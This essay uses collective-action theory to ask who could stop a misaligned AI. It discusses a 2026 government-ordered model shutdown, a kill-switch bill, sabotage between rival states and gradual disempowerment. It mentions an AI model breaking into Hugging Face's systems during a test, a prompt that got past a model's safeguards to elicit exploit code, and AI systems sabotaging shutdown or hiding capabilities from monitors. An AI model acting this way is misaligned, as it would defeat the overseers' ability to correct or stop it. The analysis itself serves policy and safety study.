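# Is Resisting a Misaligned AI a Large-Group or a Privileged-Group Problem?

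## Olson's kinds of groups and what resisting an AI involves

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. If people had to stop such a system, nearly everyone alive would gain if somebody did it, and nearly everyone could expect somebody else to. Billions of people leaving the work to others might not matter if one government or company could end the danger by cutting the power to a few buildings, but it could decide the outcome if success took strikes, votes and refusals by millions of people.

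The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965, in what became the standard account of such situations, that large groups usually fail to secure what all their members want because each member does better by leaving the work to the rest. The exception was what he called a "privileged" group, in which some member gains so much that doing the whole job alone is worthwhile. Humanity looks like a large group if one counts everyone who would benefit from resisting a misaligned AI, but possibly like a privileged one if one considers who controls the machines. Some would conclude that the few people in control are enough. Others reply that those few would need the help of many more people, or that an AI could easily divide a small group.

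### Public goods and free riding

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group if any member has it. Members therefore benefit whether or not they helped to produce it. Military defence is the usual example. Rescue from a misaligned AI would be another, since a company that shut the system down would protect its rivals and critics as well as its customers.

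Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to produce it. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning behind it. If others produce the good, I get it without contributing, and if they don't, my effort won't bring it about, so either way I am better off doing nothing. This reasoning works when a member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when contributing burdens a member more than it benefits them, and when one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Someone who can resist a misaligned AI only through a vote and a job meets these conditions almost perfectly, but an executive who can switch off the data centre may not, because the executive's own action could largely determine the outcome.

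Free riding is a strong tendency with large exceptions. In *The Back of the Invisible Hand*, the opening chapter of his book *Collective Action* (1982), the political theorist Russell Hardin wrote that American environmentalists spent less each year on their cause than 25,000 two-pack-a-day smokers spent on cigarettes. Yet surveys kept finding that a large share of Americans held strong environmental commitments. Hardin also conceded that the theory does badly at explaining voting. If people were as narrowly self-interested as it assumes, almost nobody would vote in American national elections, but about half of those eligible do.

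Governments can counter free riding with taxes. Olson observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism. He used the term "selective incentive" for any reward that goes only to those who contribute, or any punishment that falls only on those who do not. A state that sends officials to close a data centre pays them with money it has already collected by compulsion, so its citizens cannot free ride on the cost in the ordinary way. Governments can still free ride on one another, but there are only about two hundred of them, and they vary greatly in size.

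### Olson's test

Olson's test for when a member will act alone compares *V*, the value of the good to that member, with *C*, the whole cost of providing it. The member has reason to provide the good without help if *V* is greater than *C*. Olson also put the test in terms of shares. If *G* is the gain to the whole group and *F* = *V*/*G* is the member's fraction of that gain, then the member acts alone if *F* is greater than *C*/*G*. This equivalent version makes it easier to see why size might matter, because each member's fraction of the gain tends to shrink as a group grows.

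Take a good that costs 10 to provide, and three groups that want it.

| What the good is worth to the members | Gain to the whole group | Largest member's share of the gain | Share needed to act alone | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 5 and 3 | 20 | 60% | 50% | Privileged |
| 6, 6 and 6 | 18 | 33% | 56% | Intermediate |
| 0.05 each, for 1,000 members | 50 | 0.1% | 20% | Latent |

In the privileged group, the member who values the good at 12 can pay the full 10 and still come out 2 ahead, and the other two get it free. Olson expected such groups to get some of the good, though usually less than would be best for them, and he thought the largest member would bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

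No member of the intermediate group will pay 10 for something worth 6. If three members split the cost, each pays 3.33 and gains. If one then stops paying, the other two notice at once, because their shares rise from 3.33 to 5. They might carry on, since 5 is still less than 6, or stop paying too in the hope of bringing the third member back. Olson regarded the result as indeterminate. An intermediate group may or may not get its good, and getting it requires some coordination, even if only a tacit understanding.

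The latent group has the best bargain of the three, a gain of 50 for a cost of 10. Split equally, that cost is only 0.01 for each of its thousand members. But if one member withholds that 0.01, everyone else's share rises by about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, which nobody will notice or respond to. Every member can reason this way. Olson concluded that a latent group gets nothing unless someone compels its members or offers them a selective incentive.

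Suppose nations gained from stopping an AI in proportion to their populations. The United States, with roughly a twenty-fifth of the world's people, would receive about the same share of the gain. By the share version of the test, it would then have reason to bear the entire cost if the gain to the world were more than about twenty-five times that cost. If the danger were human extinction, the gain would far exceed that threshold. The test assumes that the country recognises the danger and can end it, and neither assumption is safe.

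### Whether numbers decide the matter

Olson often wrote as if size determined a group's kind, and he summarised his view as "The larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." He gave three reasons: in a larger group, each member gets a smaller fraction of the gain, a small subset of members is less likely to gain enough to act for all, and organising costs more. But he also admitted that size isn't the only factor, because a group with very unequal members that wants something very valuable relative to its cost is more likely to get it than its size suggests.

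Hardin based a correction on that admission. According to the graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Hardin*, he classified groups by *k*, the size of the smallest subgroup that "just barely stands to benefit from providing the good" without help from anyone else. A group is privileged if *k* is 1, intermediate if *k* is a little above 1, and latent if *k* is larger, regardless of its total membership.

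In the worked example, *k* is 1 for the group whose members value the good at 12, 5 and 3. It is 2 for the three members at 6, since two of them could pay 5 each and gain. For the thousand members at 0.05 it is 201, because two hundred of them would only break even. Adding a million people who each value the good at next to nothing would make the first group enormous, but *k* would still be 1. So on Hardin's measure, the billions of people who would benefit from stopping an AI do not by themselves make the problem a latent-group problem. That depends on how few of them could stop it and still come out ahead.

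A small *k* does not guarantee action, though. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the subgroup faces a collective action problem of its own, perhaps made worse by resentment of those who contribute nothing. Its members also have no good way to punish the rest, because they could do so only by withdrawing the good, and then they would lose it too.

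In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell (1988) showed that Olson's argument about group size clearly holds only where the cost of the good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. Their example is a university department whose members must share computer terminals. If half the staff want to work at any one time, ten people need five terminals and a hundred people need fifty, so one $500 terminal benefits its buyer a tenth as much in the larger department. By contrast, a bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and defending a border costs roughly the same however many people live behind it.

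With a fixed cost like this, a larger group can do better because it is more likely to include someone willing and able to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagined that one computer user in a hundred had enough interest and grant money to connect a whole installation to an international network. The chance of having at least one such user would be about 10% in an installation with 10 users, about 60% with 100, and close to certain with 1,000.

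Shutting down an AI is like the bridge, because cutting power to a data centre costs about the same whether it saves one city or all of them. In a footnote, Olson described a good so cheap that one member would buy it alone, and supposed that millions of people then joined the group while the cost stayed the same. He called the case "surely empirically trivial" and found it hard to think of practical examples. A shutdown that one operator could carry out would be an important example. The analogy with the computer users is limited, because a larger population has more users with large grants but not more owners of data centres. Oliver and Marwell noted that if the cost is too high for anyone in the group, the group's size makes no difference.

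Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) disputes Olson's claim about size on other grounds. It models rival groups competing for a prize, where a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. Members of larger groups each do less, as Olson expected. But effort usually gets harder the more a person gives. The tenth hour of campaigning in a week is harder to spare than the first, so many people giving an hour each can outdo a few people giving ten. If the burden rises steeply enough (as the square of effort, or faster), the larger group is more likely to win even when its members must divide the prize. When the prize is fully public within the group, as survival would be, the larger group is more likely to win as long as each extra hour is harder to give than the last.

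Esteban and Ray set aside members who might supply the whole effort alone, and they assumed that everyone's contributions add up. Their result therefore applies to campaigns and lobbying, but it applies little to a switch that only a few people can reach. Who controls such a switch depends more on technology and law than on the size of any group. This fits a broader point in Congleton's *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (2015), that politics, technology and culture help determine how many privileged and latent groups a society has.

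### Three ways to resist

Resisting a misaligned AI could mean halting its development, shutting it down once it is running, or refusing to work for it. Everyone stands to benefit from each of these, but different people have the power to do each one.

Halting development depends on the companies that train the most capable models, the governments with legal power over them, and their suppliers. All three groups are small. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the largest models. Nvidia designs the largest share of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. A refusal by any of these suppliers would slow development, though it would not affect chips already in use.

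The current encyclopedia article distinguishes between public goods that require people to contribute to a common effort, such as military service, and those that require people to hold back, such as limits on pollution. A halt to AI development requires holding back, so it resembles Olson's leading example of firms in a market. All the firms would earn more if every one of them restricted output, but each would rather the others did it. Olson added that an agreement among a few rival firms usually requires all of them to take part, which gives each firm a reason to hold out for better terms. AI developers negotiating a halt would be in much the same position, at least those advanced enough to build the dangerous system themselves.

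People also have less motive to act alone early on, because nobody yet knows whether the system will turn out to be misaligned. Suppose the member who valued a good at 12 and was ready to pay 10 for it is now considering a halt that has only an even chance of being necessary. The halt's expected worth to that member is 6, so a privileged group becomes one in which nobody will act alone. Ordinary people cannot halt a training run, but they can vote, lobby and protest, which is the kind of effort Esteban and Ray had in mind, in which having more people helps.

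A running system needs computers, electricity and network connections, and whoever controls these can try to shut it down. That means the developer, the cloud companies that operate the data centres, the utilities that supply them, and governments able to give orders to any of the others or to send in police or soldiers. A government, company or infrastructure operator able to shut down some or all of the machines an AI runs on is a "holder" of the power to stop it. Members of the public have no such power. The danger is likely to be clearer at this stage than it was during development, which raises the value of acting. The loss from a shutdown falls mainly on the holder and its customers, who no longer have the system's services, and it hardly depends on how many people the shutdown protects. Olson's privileged group is most plausible at this stage, although much depends on whether one holder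 can stop the AI, whether some set number must act, or whether a single holder's failure lets it survive.

Refusing to work for an AI is the only form of resistance that many people have the means to carry out. An AI without enough capable robots would need people to maintain power stations, staff chip factories, move goods and carry out its instructions in offices and armies, and any of them could refuse. But a worker who refuses alone is certain to lose wages and may be replaced within a week, with almost no effect on the AI. These workers are therefore a latent group in Olson's sense, except for a few whose skills are scarce enough that their absence would matter.

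Labour unions faced the same difficulty, and Olson credited selective incentives more than solidarity for how they overcame it. In his entry on *collective action* (2008) for *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, he pointed to the closed shop, which makes union membership a condition of employment, and the picket line, which controls who can work during a strike. He also noted that social pressure works in small groups, and sometimes in large organisations made up of many small ones. A mass refusal to work for an AI would need something similar in each workplace, or a government willing to make such work a crime.

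## The case that a few governments and companies are enough

If a few governments and companies can stop a misaligned AI by themselves, it hardly matters that mass refusal is difficult to organise. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres, and a handful of companies own most of them. An AI cannot write code, send messages or pay anyone to help it once its operators have stopped its machines. The owners of those machines, or a government that can give the owners orders, could therefore end the danger without help from the rest of the population.

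These governments and companies would also have a strong motive to resist. In an AI takeover, a government would lose its authority and a company would lose its property, and the people who run them would be in as much danger as anyone else. A large holder easily passes Olson's test because it would otherwise lose almost everything it has.

A rough calculation suggests that a company could gain by acting alone even if it thought a takeover was unlikely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, June 2026) reported that a recent funding round had valued the AI company Anthropic at $965 billion. Suppose that a takeover would wipe out a company of that value, and that switching off its best model would cost it $10 billion. If the shutdown were certain to work, the company would gain by acting alone whenever it put the chance of a takeover above about 1%. If the shutdown had a 25%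 chance of working, the threshold would be about 4%. This calculation counts only the shareholders' money, so a company that also cared about people's lives would act at a lower threshold.

Everyone else would be free riding on that company, but this would do no harm. Privileged groups tend to get too little of a good, because the member who provides it stops once providing a little more is no longer worth it to that member. This is less of a worry with a shutdown, since nobody gains from switching off half of a dangerous AI. It would matter more for safety research or monitoring, where a holder could do a little and then stop.

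Having several holders who could each end the danger would help further. If five holders each independently had an even chance of acting, the chance that none would act would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Real holders would be less independent, because the same false report could reassure all of them.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

The best real example is from June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from all customers worldwide.

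Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. A report of this reached the government.

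At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, News Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone before midnight but kept its older models running. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

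Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it notify a single company by letter that particular exports need a licence, because of an unacceptable risk that they will benefit the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

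The department had never before treated access to a model as an export. Fable's users received its answers over the internet, but not the model itself. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On June 23, one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

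Anthropic complied, but it published its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable of this, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. When Anthropic later tested several less capable models, all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

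On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Meanwhile the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give officials more early access to future models for testing. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were back in service on July 1.

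The order concerned national security, and the dispute was over what people might do with the models, not over anything the models were trying to do. The company obeyed, and nobody had to overcome resistance from the software. Anthropic also switched off only its customers' access. It kept the models' weights, the numbers that make up a model and allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy. Stopping a misaligned AI would mean stopping every copy, including any its developer did not know about.

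Even so, the episode shows how few people it can take to shut down an AI product. One official wrote to one company, and a product with hundreds of millions of users became unavailable that evening, including on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No court or legislature had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department official later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald, and four House members from both parties asked for the order's legal and factual basis in a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The controls still stayed in place until the government chose to lift them.

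The government also made the decision, while Anthropic and its customers bore most of the cost. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, claimed that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. If so, the company had decided that the danger did not justify the cost, and the threat of penalties changed its decision. Such an order makes Olson's test much easier to pass, because the holder who decides to act can leave most of the cost to others.

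The shutdown still carried a risk for the government. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. They settled in under three weeks, but a misaligned AI might have to stay off permanently.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917. In a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. They also cited a more recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Their bill would give the government a power designed for such cases.

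It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operated such a system, offered it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. Covered companies would have to remain able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down altogether. They would have 15 days to report an incident.

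The power to order a shutdown would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
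- the system's concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these is very close to the definition of a misaligned AI. The last one and the two involving concealment or interference could also allow an order before anyone was harmed.

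A company that received an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Meanwhile it would have to preserve its records and the model's weights, and government inspectors would verify the shutdown. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day, against $2 million a day for other violations. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the fines would take almost seven years to equal one year's revenue, so a fine alone might not make the largest developers comply.

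The bill's text seems to cover neither incident, although its sponsors claimed that it addresses the problems behind both. As Broadband Breakfast noted in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. The Fable dispute was about a way around safeguards, reported by researchers, that does not obviously fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident. Fable would also have had no revenue in the previous calendar year, so on a strict reading the bill would not yet have covered it. The Secretary could revise the definitions each year, which might close some of these gaps.

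In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The Republican senator John Kennedy had planned a similar measure in September, but senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. The view that a few governments and companies are enough does not depend on the bill, since the Commerce Department issued its June order without it. A clear legal power would still make another order quicker to issue and harder to challenge.

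### Sabotage by a rival state

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has authority over data centres in the other's country. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a major state could still stop a dangerous project abroad by sabotaging it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

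If one state came close to building an AI far more capable than people, it might keep control of the system and be able to dominate every other state, or lose control and endanger them all. Its rivals would want to stop the project whichever outcome they thought more likely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals could do so fairly easily, because the project would depend on large data centres that are hard to hide and need constant power and cooling. Rivals could start with espionage, go on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

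"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the standoff between states that can sabotage each other's AI projects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that the major powers are already in it. If that is right, each major state gains enough from sabotage to act alone and has the means to do it. Sabotage might never be necessary, because a government that expected its rivals to wreck its project would have little reason to rush ahead.

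Other writers doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argued that a rival could count chips and data centres and still miss a breakthrough in algorithms. David Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, found the threshold for sabotage too unclear for deterrence to be dependable. A state that waited for an unmistakable sign of danger might wait too long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, questioned whether the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds, whether sabotage would reliably stop a determined state, and whether threatening it would make the world more stable.

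Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear lines. That seems a fair answer where a government is deliberately racing for dominance and can be frightened into slowing down. It is less persuasive where a government believes its AI is under control, because that government would not expect to provoke an attack. Its rivals might then have to carry out the sabotage rather than only threaten it.

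Switching off a model loses Anthropic revenue, but bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a war that destroys much of what the attacker was trying to save. In Olson's terms, *C* could come close to *V*. If the attacker thought the danger had only an even chance of being real, the attack would pass Olson's test only if survival were worth more than twice the cost of the war. Covert sabotage has a lower *C*, though it may only delay the project.

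### The two premises

The view is right only if one or a few holders can stop the AI and at least one of them is willing to accept the losses from doing so. In June 2026 Anthropic controlled access to both models everywhere, so its decision was enough. That decision would not have been enough if copies had been running on machines in several countries.

Both premises also have to be true of the same holder. A developer might be the first to recognise the danger and be willing to sacrifice its best product, but have no power over a copy in another company's data centre. A government might have that power but not believe the warning. A government can get around this by ordering a company to act, as when the Commerce Department made the decision and Anthropic carried it out, but only if the government is convinced and has power over the company. If stopping the AI took three holders in three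 countries, each would have to count on the other two, and Olson would have called them an intermediate group instead of a privileged one.

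## The case that large numbers of people are still needed

Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in one evening, but a misaligned AI might be much harder to withdraw. Thousands of organisations might be running it, and some might no longer be able to work without it. People might also have given up control through many small decisions, without anyone seeing a reason to act at any particular point. In either case, stopping the AI would depend on far more people than stopping Fable did.

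### An AI that thousands of organisations run

Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published the weights of some of their models and cannot recall the copies that other people run. Suppose a thousand companies were running copies of a misaligned AI, and the danger would end only if at least 600 of them stopped. A company that stopped on its own would lose the AI's services while barely reducing the danger. Hardin's *k* would be at least 600, and the companies would be a latent group even though each could switch off its own machines.

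A government could order the companies in its territory to stop, but it would still have to find all the copies of the AI on an internet made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks.

The disruption caused by stopping AI could be a bigger obstacle than the number of companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say rival states could sabotage a dangerous AI project, but they also describe a later stage when switching off AI would be like switching off the power grid. Companies would need AI to keep up with competitors that used it, armed forces would need it for defence, and workers would have lost the skills to take over from it. Sabotage looks most practical before that stage, while the project is still in a few data centres.

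The members of the earlier privileged group value a good at 12, 5 and 3. If reliance on the AI raises the cost from 10 to 15, the first member needs the second, and at 18 it takes all three. Above 20, the group would lose by acting. The rising cost has turned a privileged group into an intermediate one and then a helpless one, though its members value the good as much as before. If everyone's survival were plainly at stake, even these costs would be worth bearing, but a government unsure of the danger would face a certain and very large loss from acting.

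Ordinary people determine how large the loss from shutting down AI would be. If enough nurses, clerks and engineers can still do their jobs without AI, a government can bear the loss of switching it off. Each hospital that keeps its staff in practice slightly reduces the loss facing whoever has to order a shutdown. Keeping staff in practice is also a public good, and a hospital has little reason to pay for it, since the training is expensive and nearly all the benefit goes to others.

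### A loss of influence without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and all three need people in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, although it is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

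In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. Companies make what workers want because workers spend their wages on it. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Strikes would also put little pressure on employers that needed no staff. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into other work, but AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. A company that still had people review every decision would then be slower than its rivals and might not survive.

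Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out when their communities failed, which limited how much harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and keep people company could spread an ideology whether or not it helped its followers. They could also try out new versions faster than people learned to resist them.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive to the people they governed. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would be in a similar position. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not face that risk. AI surveillance might also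 let it break up a protest before it had properly begun.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let a healthy state correct a failing economy, or a healthy culture correct a failing state, can also spread the damage. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which can win them laws that make them richer still. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their living just when it has stopped depending on their taxes. Asking the government to protect culture from AI would similarly give officials more control over what people read and say.

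Each step in this process is a free-rider problem. A company that replaces its accountants with AI gets the whole saving and suffers only a tiny fraction of the general loss of human influence, and keeping them would do almost nothing to prevent that loss. No single replacement is important enough for a government to reverse. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help, because all the AI systems involved might be doing exactly what their owners asked, without concealment or sabotage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where the decline in human control might be too subtle for anyone to detect until commanders had given up their authority.

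Relying on AI is not always harmful. *Who's in Charge* (2026), which looks at how people use chatbots, distinguishes between deferring to an assistant and being disempowered by it. Deference becomes harmful when it distorts someone's picture of reality or leads to judgements that don't reflect their own values. For whole societies, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* that delegation amounts to permanent disempowerment only when people no longer have a realistic way to take their authority back. But it would be hard to tell in advance which act of delegation would make the loss permanent, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an unsolved research problem.

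The AI systems in this argument need not be misaligned, but the argument still bears on resistance to a misaligned AI, because such an AI might appear in a society that already relied heavily on AI for work and government. Workers there could not stop it by refusing to work, and officials might not know how to govern without it.

### Whether the people in charge would let it happen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objected that a few countries and companies lead AI development, and that the dozens of people who run them would have strong reasons to keep control. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would know what was coming. Because they would be few and would deal with one another repeatedly, they could more easily reach agreements and punish broken promises. Davidson accepted that most people might lose their influence, but expected it to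 pass to owners and officials. He guessed that everyone losing power, even with the technical problem of alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In a comment on the essay, Kulveit denied that dozens of people control a state or a large corporation, arguing that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. The British government, for example, does many things in the name of a king who has almost no say in them. An AI that served an institution faithfully might therefore leave its human leaders approving decisions they had not made. If this is right, the few people on whom a shutdown depends may have less freedom to act than their titles suggest.

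David Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that English kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads, and that the landed aristocracy could see the Industrial Revolution happening but mostly missed out on the new wealth. One reader of Davidson's essay objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and James II was deposed after defying Parliament. The reader seems right about the kings, and the aristocrats are a better example of gradual decline. But kings gave way partly because large numbers of people could fight them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take that ability away.

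Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. There might be hundreds of leaders, counting senior staff at AI companies, government officials and owners. Most would expect to stay alive and comfortable, so they would have little selfish reason to stop. Countries might be unable to check one another's promises, since verifying that a foreign AI would keep to an agreement could require inspecting its training data and code, which no government would allow for fear of revealing its secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought power would be concentrated enough to make an agreement easier. That argument is strongest where the leaders themselves would suffer. If they would stay rich while everyone else lost influence, their small number would not help anyone else, because they would not want to reverse the process.

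Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, raises a different objection, that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes society sliding towards disaster with hardly any organised opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects AI to provoke similar conflict between the people who live off the AI industry and those who lose their jobs or independence to it. Many of those losing out would be skilled professionals, who might organise better than the machine-breakers did. But he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. His argument is a good reason to doubt that people would give in quietly, but a weaker reason to think they would win, particularly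 if they waited until employers and armies could do without them.

### Park and Tegmark's model

Even a large movement could fail if it were badly divided. The physicists Park and Tegmark (2023) modeled this problem mathematically in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. In their model, a "pro-human movement" that wants to restrict AI to helping people do their work opposes what they call the AI replacement movement, the companies and other groups that want to be free to replace workers with AI. Park and Tegmark were concerned that artists, actors and writers were already losing their livelihoods while workers who expected to be safe left them to fight alone.

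The pro-human movement consists of *m* equal parts and its opponent of *n* equal parts. The letter *s* stands for the opponent's total strength divided by the movement's, so at *s* = 2 the opponent is twice as strong overall. The two sides fight a series of battles, each between one part of the movement and one part of the opponent, and a side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of its part. If the movement's total strength is 1, each of its parts has strength 1/*m*, and each of the opponent's has *s*/*n*. Dividing the second by the first gives

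*r* = *sm*/*n*

which is the odds against the movement in any one battle. At *r* = 1 the battle is even, and at *r* = 2 the movement loses two battles out of three.

The movement wins the whole conflict once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and is defeated once it has lost *m* more than it has won. Its chance of winning is

(1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m*+*n*))

or *m*/(*m*+*n*) if *r* is exactly 1. The same formula gives the chance that a gambler who starts with *m* coins will win all *n* of an opponent's coins before going broke, when the gambler bets one coin at a time and the odds against winning each bet are *r* to 1.

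Suppose the opponent is divided into ten parts and has four times the movement's strength in total. If the movement is a single bloc, *r* is 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, and the movement's chance of winning is (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4^11), or about 0.60. The table gives results for other cases, all with *n* = 10.

| Opponent's relative strength (*s*) | Blocs in the movement (*m*) | *r* | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning overall |
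|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 71% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 33% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 71% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.33 |

Splitting into five blocs cuts the chance of beating the stronger opponent from better than even to about one in a thousand. Two blocs do slightly better than one against the weaker opponent, because they can survive an early defeat. A single bloc is more likely to win each battle, but it is finished as soon as it has lost one more than it has won. With ten opposing parts, one bloc becomes the better choice at about *s* = 2.5. Park and Tegmark proved that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent, and that the chance of beating such an opponent falls towards zero as the movement splits into more parts.

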